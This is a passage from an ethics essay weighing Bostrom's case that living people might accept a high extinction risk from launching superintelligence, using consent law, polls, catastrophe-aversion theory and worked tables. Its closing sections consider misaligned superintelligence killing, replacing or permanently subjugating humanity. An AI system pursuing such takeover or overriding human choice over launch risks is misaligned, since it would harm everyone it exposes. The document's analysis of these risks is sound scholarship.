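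Governments have stronger grounds to require vaccination, because an infected person endangers others. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The judges indicated that they might protect someone whose health made vaccination dangerous. Someone who opposes launching superintelligence does not expose others to infection, but would be helping to keep a possible cure from them.

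People also expose one another to danger without asking whenever they drive or run a factory, so a rule against all such risks would be absurd. But the accepted levels are low. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industrial plant should normally impose no more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death on a member of the public. A launch with a 20 per cent risk would impose 2,000 times that risk in a single day.

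Bostrom could answer that a factory does not offer its neighbours centuries of life. George Washington's 1777 order to inoculate the Continental Army against smallpox is a better precedent for him. Doctors scratched live virus into soldiers' skin, which killed perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of them, whereas smallpox caught naturally often killed 20 or 30 per cent of patients. The soldiers had no choice. Washington was right to act, but he imposed a risk of about 2 per cent during an epidemic, with a method doctors had used in America for more than 50 years.

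### Re A and one operation on two people

The twins whom the court called Jodie and Mary were born in Manchester in August 2000, joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. The strain on Jodie's heart would probably kill both girls within three to six months. Surgeons could separate them at little risk to Jodie, but Mary would die within minutes. Their parents, devout Catholics, could not consent to killing one daughter to save the other.

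The hospital asked the courts for permission to operate, and the Court of Appeal gave it in September. Mary died during the operation that November. Jodie recovered and went home with her parents.

The judges refused to rank the girls by the worth of their lives. Ward instead considered what the operation could do for each girl in her actual condition. Jodie could gain a long and fairly normal life, while Mary would lose a few months. He called the operation the lesser evil and compared the surgeons to people defending Jodie, who was dying because Mary depended on her body. Lord Justice Brooke relied on the Victorian judge James Stephen's three conditions for a defence of necessity. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than reasonably necessary, and its harm must not be disproportionate to the harm it avoids.

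Stephen's conditions don't mention consent, which helps the case for a launch. If everyone will die without treatment, perhaps someone may act to save as many as possible, even if some people object. A launch would also be fairer than the separation in one respect, because nobody would choose a victim in advance. Everyone would face the same danger and have a chance at the same reward.

But Ward expected people to stretch the ruling and stated its limits. It does not let a doctor kill a patient merely because the patient cannot survive. It applies only when nobody can save one person without causing the other's death, the other's continued existence will soon kill that person, and the other could never live independently. Young people aren't killing the old by staying alive, and most young people can expect to live for decades.

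A launch would also have trouble meeting Stephen's conditions. As long as safety research is lowering the risk, launching now does more harm than is reasonably necessary. Most of the deaths it might prevent are decades away, which leaves time to look for another cure.

The twins were babies, so the court was overruling their parents' refusal rather than their own. Under the law as Ward described it, he could not have overruled a competent adult's refusal. Mary also had her own barristers, who argued for her interests before judges with no stake in the result. No comparable court could hear a case on behalf of everyone a launch might kill.

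### The taxi driver and the rising bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

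Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He thinks three differences gave Altman an even stronger obligation to hold back. The driver knows the odds, but nobody had a reliable estimate of them for GPT-5. The model's possible benefits were far greater than a gain of five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. Altman had also asked almost none of the people he might endanger, whereas the driver asks his passengers.

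The passengers are healthy, however, so the example has the same weakness as Russian roulette. Suppose one of them is having a heart attack, and a five-minute delay would reduce her chance of survival from 90 to 80 per cent. Jumping the gap would raise it to about 89 per cent but lower each of the others' chances of survival by one percentage point. Many families would tell the driver to jump. He should still ask, and he could let out anyone who refused, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI launch.

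Häggström doubts that informed consent in the medical sense can work for a project that affects everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that if every affected person had a veto, large projects would be impossible. Hansson also thought that any weaker arrangement should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström instead wants democratic consent, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

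He suggests that the closest comparison may be geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate. In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later study of sunlight-reflecting particles. The flight would have released no particles, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. An advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted the public, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

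Consent to the release of one AI model would not cover the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns that if a developer applied such a figure separately to each new model, the total risk would soon become very high. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, the chance that humanity had survived would be slightly below half.

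### Bostrom's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He accuses Bostrom of elitism for leaving consent out. He also thinks an ordinary person would probably find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

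Bostrom told Jan Kulveit that one can analyse the trade-offs without settling who ought to decide, and that reply also applies to this complaint. He added that the decision will probably not be made through the most legitimate process, so people with some influence over it need to know which way to nudge it. That is a reasonable purpose for a paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, because a developer who follows the analysis and launches without asking has also settled who decides.

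They also disagree about what people want. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may not match a person's interests, because people misjudge the facts or give the answer that sounds respectable. Häggström says that overriding people's preferences for that reason would be paternalism, and that he can accept some paternalism, but not with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom considers people's love for one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this leaves out his own concern for future generations, who cannot consent.

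### Unanimity, majorities and imagined agreement

If every competent adult had a patient's veto, a single refusal would stop the launch. Häggström admits that such a veto would amount to a ban and does not ask for it. A ban also has victims, because about 62 million people die each year and some of them would have accepted the gamble. Waiting therefore would not have everyone's consent either.

The law treats refusing a treatment differently from demanding one. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The risk to Shimp was small. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order him to donate, and McFall died soon afterwards. By that standard, people who will die without superintelligence cannot make others risk their lives to get it.

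But Shimp withheld only his own marrow. Someone who vetoed a launch would keep a treatment from billions of people who might want it, even if others were ready to provide it. The case therefore supports a strong presumption against imposing the risk, but it doesn't show that one person's refusal should outweigh everyone else's wish to be treated.

A majority vote avoids giving anyone that much power. But if 60 per cent of the world's people voted for a launch, it would endanger the 3.2 billion who had not. Democracies do make minorities accept decisions that may kill them, as when a parliament declares war and conscripts people who opposed it. Those people can campaign against the war and vote the government out, but nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

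Many democracies also protect some rights from majority vote, and a majority of patients on a ward cannot vote to operate on the rest. There is no world electorate, and a vote in the United States could not bind people in India. Children would have no vote, although they would be risking the most years of ordinary life. Majority consent would still be a great improvement on a decision by a few companies, because the companies would have to explain the risk to the public and accept a refusal.

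Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Bostrom's calculation for the whole population is similar in form. A person who didn't know their age would expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence. With a 3 per cent discount rate, they might accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 44 per cent.

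The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, so it can't bind people as a real one does. Doctors rely on imagined consent when a patient is unconscious, but they stop relying on it once the patient wakes up and refuses. Harsanyi's reasoning may show that a policy is fair, but it can't replace asking people who already know their age whether they want the treatment.

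### Why old and young patients disagree

The thresholds below are calculated from Bostrom's formulas for people with different life expectancies. He does not give these figures himself. The last column assumes a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
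|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 97% | None |
| 8 | 99% | 80% | None |
| 20 | 99% | 62% | 6 years |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 15 years |
| 70 | 95% | 31% | 25 years |

Without discounting, people of all ages should accept almost any risk, because 1,400 years is far longer than any of them has left to live. With discounting, they disagree sharply. In a rich country, someone in their early eighties has about eight years left and a child of ten has about 70. If the launch carried a 50 per cent risk, it would be a good gamble for the older person and a bad one for the child. If everyone waited for the launch date that was best for the child, the older person would have only about a 5 per cent chance of living to see it.

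The table understates the difference because it gives each person a constant death rate. Under that assumption, about one in 70 children would die each year, far above the real figure. If the child were certain to live exactly 70 more years and the older person exactly eight, the break-even risk would be about 10 per cent for the child and 78 per cent for the older person.

People's health and wealth also affect how much risk they might accept. Bostrom says that people with miserable lives could rationally accept more danger for a chance at a much better life, while comfortable people have more to lose. In a hospital, these two groups could have their operations on different days, or not at all. With AI, everyone would have to share one launch date, so any date would favour some people over others.

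### Priority to the worse-off

Bostrom argues that this conflict strengthens the case for launching sooner. Many moral philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier.

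Suppose half the population has eight years left to live and the other half has 70. With the 3 per cent discount rate, the break-even risk for the whole group is 55 per cent if everyone counts equally. If each older person counts three times as much as each younger one, the break-even risk rises to 68 per cent. The launch could then go ahead at more than twice the younger half's own break-even risk.

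The older half may not be worse off, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom answers this objection with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 of a genetic disease. A single dose of medicine would let one live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because the child has lived for less time. He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which are the same in this example.

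That is a good reason not to hold people's age against them. But the medicine in the example does no harm to the person who goes without it. Hospitals often give donor livers to the sickest patients first, but they don't endanger healthy people's lives to get more livers. The claims of the worse-off are strongest when others would have to give up money or convenience, and weaker when others might be killed.

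The argument also assumes that the worse-off would receive the cure. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2 per cent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were getting them. Bostrom sets aside which countries would benefit most. If a launch exposed everyone to the risk at once but the cure took decades to reach the poor, many of them would die before it arrived, so the poor would have less reason to favour an early launch.

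### Opinion polls on superintelligence

Polls can show whether the majority that Häggström asks for exists, though a poll result isn't consent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, reports its 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Respondents first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". Sixty-four per cent wanted developers either never to build such AI or to hold off until it was "proven safe and controllable", so the figure includes people who would accept it on conditions.

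The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) distinguishes support for regulation from support for prohibition. The institute, which favours stronger rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Most questions offered two policies and gave the strongest objection to each. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent no rules.

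British opinion may be less permissive. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and 60 per cent supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. All three surveys were for organisations that want tighter control of AI, and the wording of their questions could have affected the results. Still, large American majorities favour letting development continue only under safety requirements.

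None of these questions gave a probability that everyone would die or offered a life of many centuries in return. A respondent who wants proof of safety might accept a 1 per cent risk, or might mean no risk at all. The surveys therefore can't confirm Häggström's guess that people would laugh at Bostrom's offer. Researchers would have to ask people directly whether they would take the gamble, as Mark Thompson did with arthritis patients, and do so in many countries besides Britain and the United States.

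## One patient's death and the death of everyone

Even if most people in every country had voted for the gamble, a launch would differ from eight billion separate operations, because everyone would survive or die together. The fourth premise, that what is acceptable for one patient is acceptable for humanity, implies that this difference doesn't matter.

### Separate and shared risks

If 1,000 patients each have an operation with a 10 per cent risk of death, and the deaths are independent, about 900 patients will survive. There is a better than 99 per cent chance that the number of survivors will be between 870 and 930. If the same 1,000 people instead all take a drug from a single batch with a 10 per cent chance of being lethal, they face a shared risk, because one event decides what happens to all of them.

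| | Separate 10% risks | One shared 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that everyone survives | Practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 10% |

The break-even rule gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only each person's own chance of dying. Patients who cared about nobody else would have no reason to prefer one case to the other.

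Most people care about somebody else. Some parents of young children take separate flights so that the children are less likely to lose both of them. If each plane had a 1 per cent chance of crashing, flying separately would cut the chance of losing both from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It wouldn't make either parent safer, and it would nearly double the chance that the children lose one or the other. The parents accept this because the children need at least one parent alive.

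### Whether a shared risk is worse

Some safety rules give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites allow an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in ten million years. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely. Officials wrote these guidelines for places such as chemical plants, but if they applied to eight billion deaths, they would forbid almost any research with even the slightest chance of killing everyone.

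In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that aversion to catastrophes can conflict with fairness. Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect two people. The first will certainly kill a particular person and spare the other. The second gives each of them a separate 50 per cent chance of dying. Both policies cause one death on average, but many people would think it fairer to spread the risk. Spreading it creates a 25 per cent chance that both die and a 25 per cent chance that neither does. Anyone who prefers to spread the risk, and judges policies only by the number of deaths, must also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

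Keeney's result assumes that only the number of deaths matters. A government could value equal risk for its own sake and still dislike the possibility that both people die, but it would then need a reason other than the number of deaths.

In 2010, the economist Marc Fleurbaey gave a reason to prefer shared risks. His method assesses how well off people are in each possible outcome, with a penalty for inequality, and then averages over the outcomes. The penalty applies when patients face separate risks, since some will almost certainly die while others live, but not when they share a risk and all live or all die.

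A simple version gives each survivor a welfare of 1 and each dead patient 0. It averages the square roots of everyone's welfare and squares the result, which penalises inequality. If 1,000 patients face separate risks of 10 per cent and 900 survive, the outcome scores 0.9², or 0.81. If they share a single 10 per cent risk, the outcome has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring 0, so the average score is 0.90. On this measure, any shared risk below 19 per cent is better than separate risks of 10 per cent.

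Fleurbaey's reasoning supports Bostrom's argument. If everyone would have the same fate, nobody would end up worse off than others, so society has less reason to overrule a gamble that each member would take. But old and young people would not all take the gamble on AI. Fleurbaey's measure also covers only the welfare of the people at risk. If 1,000 patients die, their families and their town carry on, but after human extinction nobody would be left to do so.

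Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the research on attitudes to catastrophe in 2017 and found no clear evidence that people mind one large accident more than many small ones with the same total deaths. But those accidents all leave a society behind, so the research doesn't settle whether to treat extinction differently. The best reason to do so is that extinction would destroy more than the lives of the people exposed to the risk.

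### The exchange about footnote 21

The looser reading of the catastrophe probability, as the expected fraction of humanity that dies, comes from footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that, on this reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies has the same value in the simplest model as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Today, that would mean killing almost 7.8 billion people for the benefit of 240 million. The trade would be narrowly acceptable under the model, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have left now.

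The commenter thought nearly everyone would find such a killing horrible, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse. The 240 million survivors of the killing could have descendants, while a failed launch would leave nobody. The commenter concluded that people should reject the gamble too, unless they are purely selfish or would support the killing. Choosing the victims at random, or choosing whole groups of families and friends so that fewer survivors were bereaved, wouldn't make the killing acceptable to the commenter.

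Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is "acceptable", and that the model leaves out much that his later ones include. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. Finally, a lottery gives everyone the same chance but very different outcomes, and some people object to that inequality too.

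The commenter accepted the correction about the word "acceptable" but said the argument also applied to the later models. In the worked example from the waiting model, the best launch date for people now alive comes when the risk is 32 per cent, which is equivalent to the certain loss of about 2.6 billion people. The commenter compared calculating that date to modelling the best time to do something horrible.

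The commenter's conclusion does not follow, because one act can be more wrong than another even if its outcome is better. A surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five others with the organs leaves more people alive than a surgeon who lets the five die, but only the first surgeon commits murder. Someone can therefore consider the mass killing more wrong than the gamble while agreeing that the gamble could cause a greater loss.

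Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing technology to progress works better for a government that allows AI by declining to ban it than for a company that launches a system with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. The company exposes people to that risk by its own act.

His point about unequal outcomes is consistent with Fleurbaey's method, which would also rank the gamble above the lottery. But equality would have to matter a great deal to outweigh the survival of 240 million people and all their descendants, and it would be odd to say that their survival made the outcome worse.

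The commenter's argument is most useful for testing whether someone really counts only present lives. If they would rather 3 per cent of humanity survived for certain than take a 3 per cent chance that everyone survives, it is probably partly because they want humanity to continue.

### What would be lost besides present lives

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Those who hold further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held a view of this second kind, compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued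 that losing the last 1 per cent would be far worse than losing the other 99.

The later losses could include science, art and projects that take many generations, as well as future lives. Torres describes an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth. Sagan assumed that humanity would last another ten million years with a stable population and lifespans of 100 years. Some philosophers give much higher figures because they include digital people in computers around other stars.

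On the person-affecting view, nobody is harmed by never existing. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would, without making anyone else worse off, create a woman called Eve who would have 60 happy years. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists to have a complaint, so on this view nobody has a duty to press it. Pummer still counts the suffering a life would contain as a reason against creating it. Bostrom's models include neither the happiness nor the suffering of people who don't yet exist.

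Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks an AI catastrophe would be unimaginably terrible because it would kill more than eight billion people. So a person can count only present lives and still reject Bostrom's gamble. To reach Bostrom's thresholds, they must also agree to weigh the deaths from a failed launch against the years of life gained from a successful one.

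### The person-affecting view as a basis for policy

One commenter on LessWrong called a purely person-affecting analysis "deeply sociopathic" and said that it should obviously not guide society's decisions. The commenter also argued that the choice of ethical view largely determines the answer. If humanity should gamble almost anything to make the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then it follows without any detailed modelling that humanity should gamble on AI.

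Bostrom answered that governments usually have an even narrower concern. They give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. They spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to later generations. He granted that no government follows one moral theory consistently, but he thought "benefit existing citizens" described what governments do less inaccurately than "benefit all possible future people equally".

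The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Rules on nuclear waste cover hundreds of years, and almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Bostrom's evidence shows that governments discount the future heavily, but his models give future generations no weight at all.

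Bostrom has a better defence of the paper as philosophy. His earlier articles took an impersonal view that is even further from how governments behave, and he asked whether critics would condemn those too. Philosophers often work out what one theory implies before combining it with others. He suggested that the person-affecting view could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share the decision, but then its answer would be only one of the votes.

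Even a theory that counts only living people has to decide what is good for them. Kulveit pointed out on LessWrong that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside. His results therefore leave out something many living people want, as well as the interests of people not yet born.

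### How bad people think extinction is

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In one, they asked about 1,250 British adults to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. People who chose the second judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

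The researchers assigned participants at random to five versions of the question.

| Version | Judged extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Plain question about people dying | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% |
| Reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% |
| Humanity has a long future far better than the present | 77% |

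Another LessWrong commenter, who favours faster AI development, cited this study as evidence that most people care mainly about those now alive. The answers to the plain question support that. But the share roughly doubled when the catastrophe killed zebras or caused infertility instead, which suggests that the thought of billions of human deaths had distracted people from the future. Reminding people of the future had a similar effect, though reminders can also steer people's answers.

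The last row is awkward for advocates of a launch, who promise a future far better than the present. When the researchers described such a future, about three-quarters of participants thought that extinction was uniquely bad. The promise of a better future gives people more reason both to gamble for their own sake and to avoid risking that future. However, the participants compared outcomes and did not say what risk of extinction they would accept.

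### How much weight future generations need

The commenter who cited Schubert and colleagues also rejected the longtermist argument for delay, which holds that protecting enormous numbers of future lives matters more than helping present people sooner. The commenter argued that if each of more than 10²³ possible people counted for much, the eight billion alive today would count for almost nothing by comparison. They called this "a ghastly moral stance" and would reject it even if AI were more dangerous than they believed. But they admitted that their own case for speed depended largely on the risk being low.

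Someone can give future people less weight than present people but still give them some. Let B be the value of all later lives, in years per person now alive. Never launching is then worth 40 + B, and launching now is worth (1 − x)(1,400 + B), so the break-even risk is 1,360/(1,400 + B). On Sagan's figures, 62,500 future people would live for each person alive today, for a total of 6.25 million years of life. The next table applies different weights to those years. It assumes that humanity would last as long without superintelligence as it would after a successful launch.

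| Weight of a future person's year compared with a living person's | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One ten-thousandth | 67% |
| One thousandth | 18% |
| One hundredth | 2% |
| Equal | 0.02% |

A person could care 1,000 times as much about the living as about future people and still refuse to launch an AI with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's highest thresholds for acceptable risk therefore hold only if people give later generations almost no weight.

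The table assumes that humanity would not die out without superintelligence, which favours refusal. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but also prolongs the danger from technologies such as synthetic biology. Suppose humanity had a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself without superintelligence and none after a successful launch. Even someone who gave future people equal weight might then accept a launch risk of up to about 10 per cent, if the alternative were never to launch.

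Binder, whose timing model appeared earlier, was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. A few per cent is far below 97 per cent, and accepting it is the best bet only when waiting longer would add more danger than it removed.

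Waiting looks much better to someone who counts future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the delay would forfeit only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve. People alive today cannot wait that long, so the two views differ more on when to launch than on whether to launch.

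A reader of Bostrom's post considered a compromise in which people alive today give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the worked example, this moves the launch from about nine years away to about 22 and halves the risk from 32 to 16 per cent. They would still have a life expectancy of nearly 700 years, on Bostrom's assumptions. Anyone who cares moderately about posterity would have good reason to accept this compromise, though about 23 per cent of the people now alive would die during the extra wait.

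### Learning from the dead

Louis Washkansky received the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967 and died 18 days later. Surgeons performed more than 100 heart transplants the next year, but most of the patients died within months and nearly every hospital stopped. Norman Shumway's team at Stanford continued and learned to detect rejection early by taking samples of heart muscle through a vein. A better drug, ciclosporin, later helped to control rejection. Today well over 80% of recipients survive the first year. Washkansky gained little from his operation, but surgeons could use what they learned from it to treat others.

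This kind of learning also changes the comparison between separate and shared risks. The 1,000 patients have the same number of expected deaths in both cases only if they all have their operations at once. Suppose an operation is equally likely to be harmless or to kill 40 per cent of patients, and nobody knows which. The average risk is 20 per cent. A surgeon who operated on one patient at a time and stopped after the second death would lose two patients if the operation was dangerous and none if it was harmless, so expected deaths would be one. If all 1,000 patients faced a shared risk of 20 per cent, expected deaths would be 200, and there would be no chance to stop.

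Even a worthwhile operation sometimes kills patients, so surgeons need more than two deaths to tell a bad operation from bad luck. Trials have stopping rules to help make that judgment. But if the first AI catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to work out what went wrong or to stop it from happening again. This loss of learning is separate from the loss of future generations, and it matters even to someone who cares only about people alive now.

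In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made an early case against the medical comparison, based on the same difference in scale. They said that deciding about AI is not like weighing a new drug's risks and side effects, because the risks of AI are global and "extinction is forever". They argued that developers should go slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001 per cent a century. To the objection that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, they replied that it could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct.

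In the worked example, the risk would take about 211 years to fall to their standard of 0.001 per cent. Everyone alive today would be dead by then unless medicine had found another way to slow ageing. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a drug trial can fail without ending medicine, but in their answer they do not weigh those deaths against the extra safety.

Developers can also learn from AI failures that people survive. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could reduce such learning. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended, and people would have had less time to adapt to weaker systems. This is a reason to develop AI in small steps, but doing so helps with the final step to superintelligence only if superintelligence fails in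 ways already seen in weaker systems.

### Permanent bans

Refusing to launch could also be irreversible. Bostrom fears that a short government moratorium might become a "permaban", so that nobody ever gets the benefits. He thinks the danger would be greatest under a strictly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere else. The enforcement system might also become totalitarian. Matthew Barnett similarly argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, that a lasting ban might require something close to a world government.

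In the worked example from Bostrom's model, launching at once gives people now alive 700 expected years of life, waiting for the best date gives 774, and never launching gives 40. If a pause had more than about a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, they would do better on average to launch immediately, despite the 50 per cent risk. Someone who wants humanity to survive would judge a permanent ban differently, because people would still exist under it.

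A later generation could repeal a ban on AI if it decided the ban was a mistake. Swedish voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and thirty years later their parliament allowed new reactors again. A global ban with powerful enforcers would be harder to end, and repeal would come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

### Failures that leave survivors

Misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Bostrom cites several writers who hold this view, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that sparing humans would take very little of a superintelligence's resources and that it might care about them slightly. If some people survived, there could still be later generations. Survivors might also understand what had gone wrong, but they could act on that knowledge only if they regained some control over the system.

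Some further-loss views would not count the replacement of humans by AI as extinction. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence, while the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. Under these definitions, much of the future's value might survive a launch that killed every human. That would be little comfort to a patient, and it means the impersonal view supports caution only if the AI's future would be worth much less than ours.

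Survival could also be worse than death. Several commenters on Bostrom's post feared that AI, or the few people who controlled it, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's simplest model leaves out this possibility. If a launch had a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the highest tolerable chance of death would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If those years were ten times as bad, the launch would not be worthwhile even with no risk of death.
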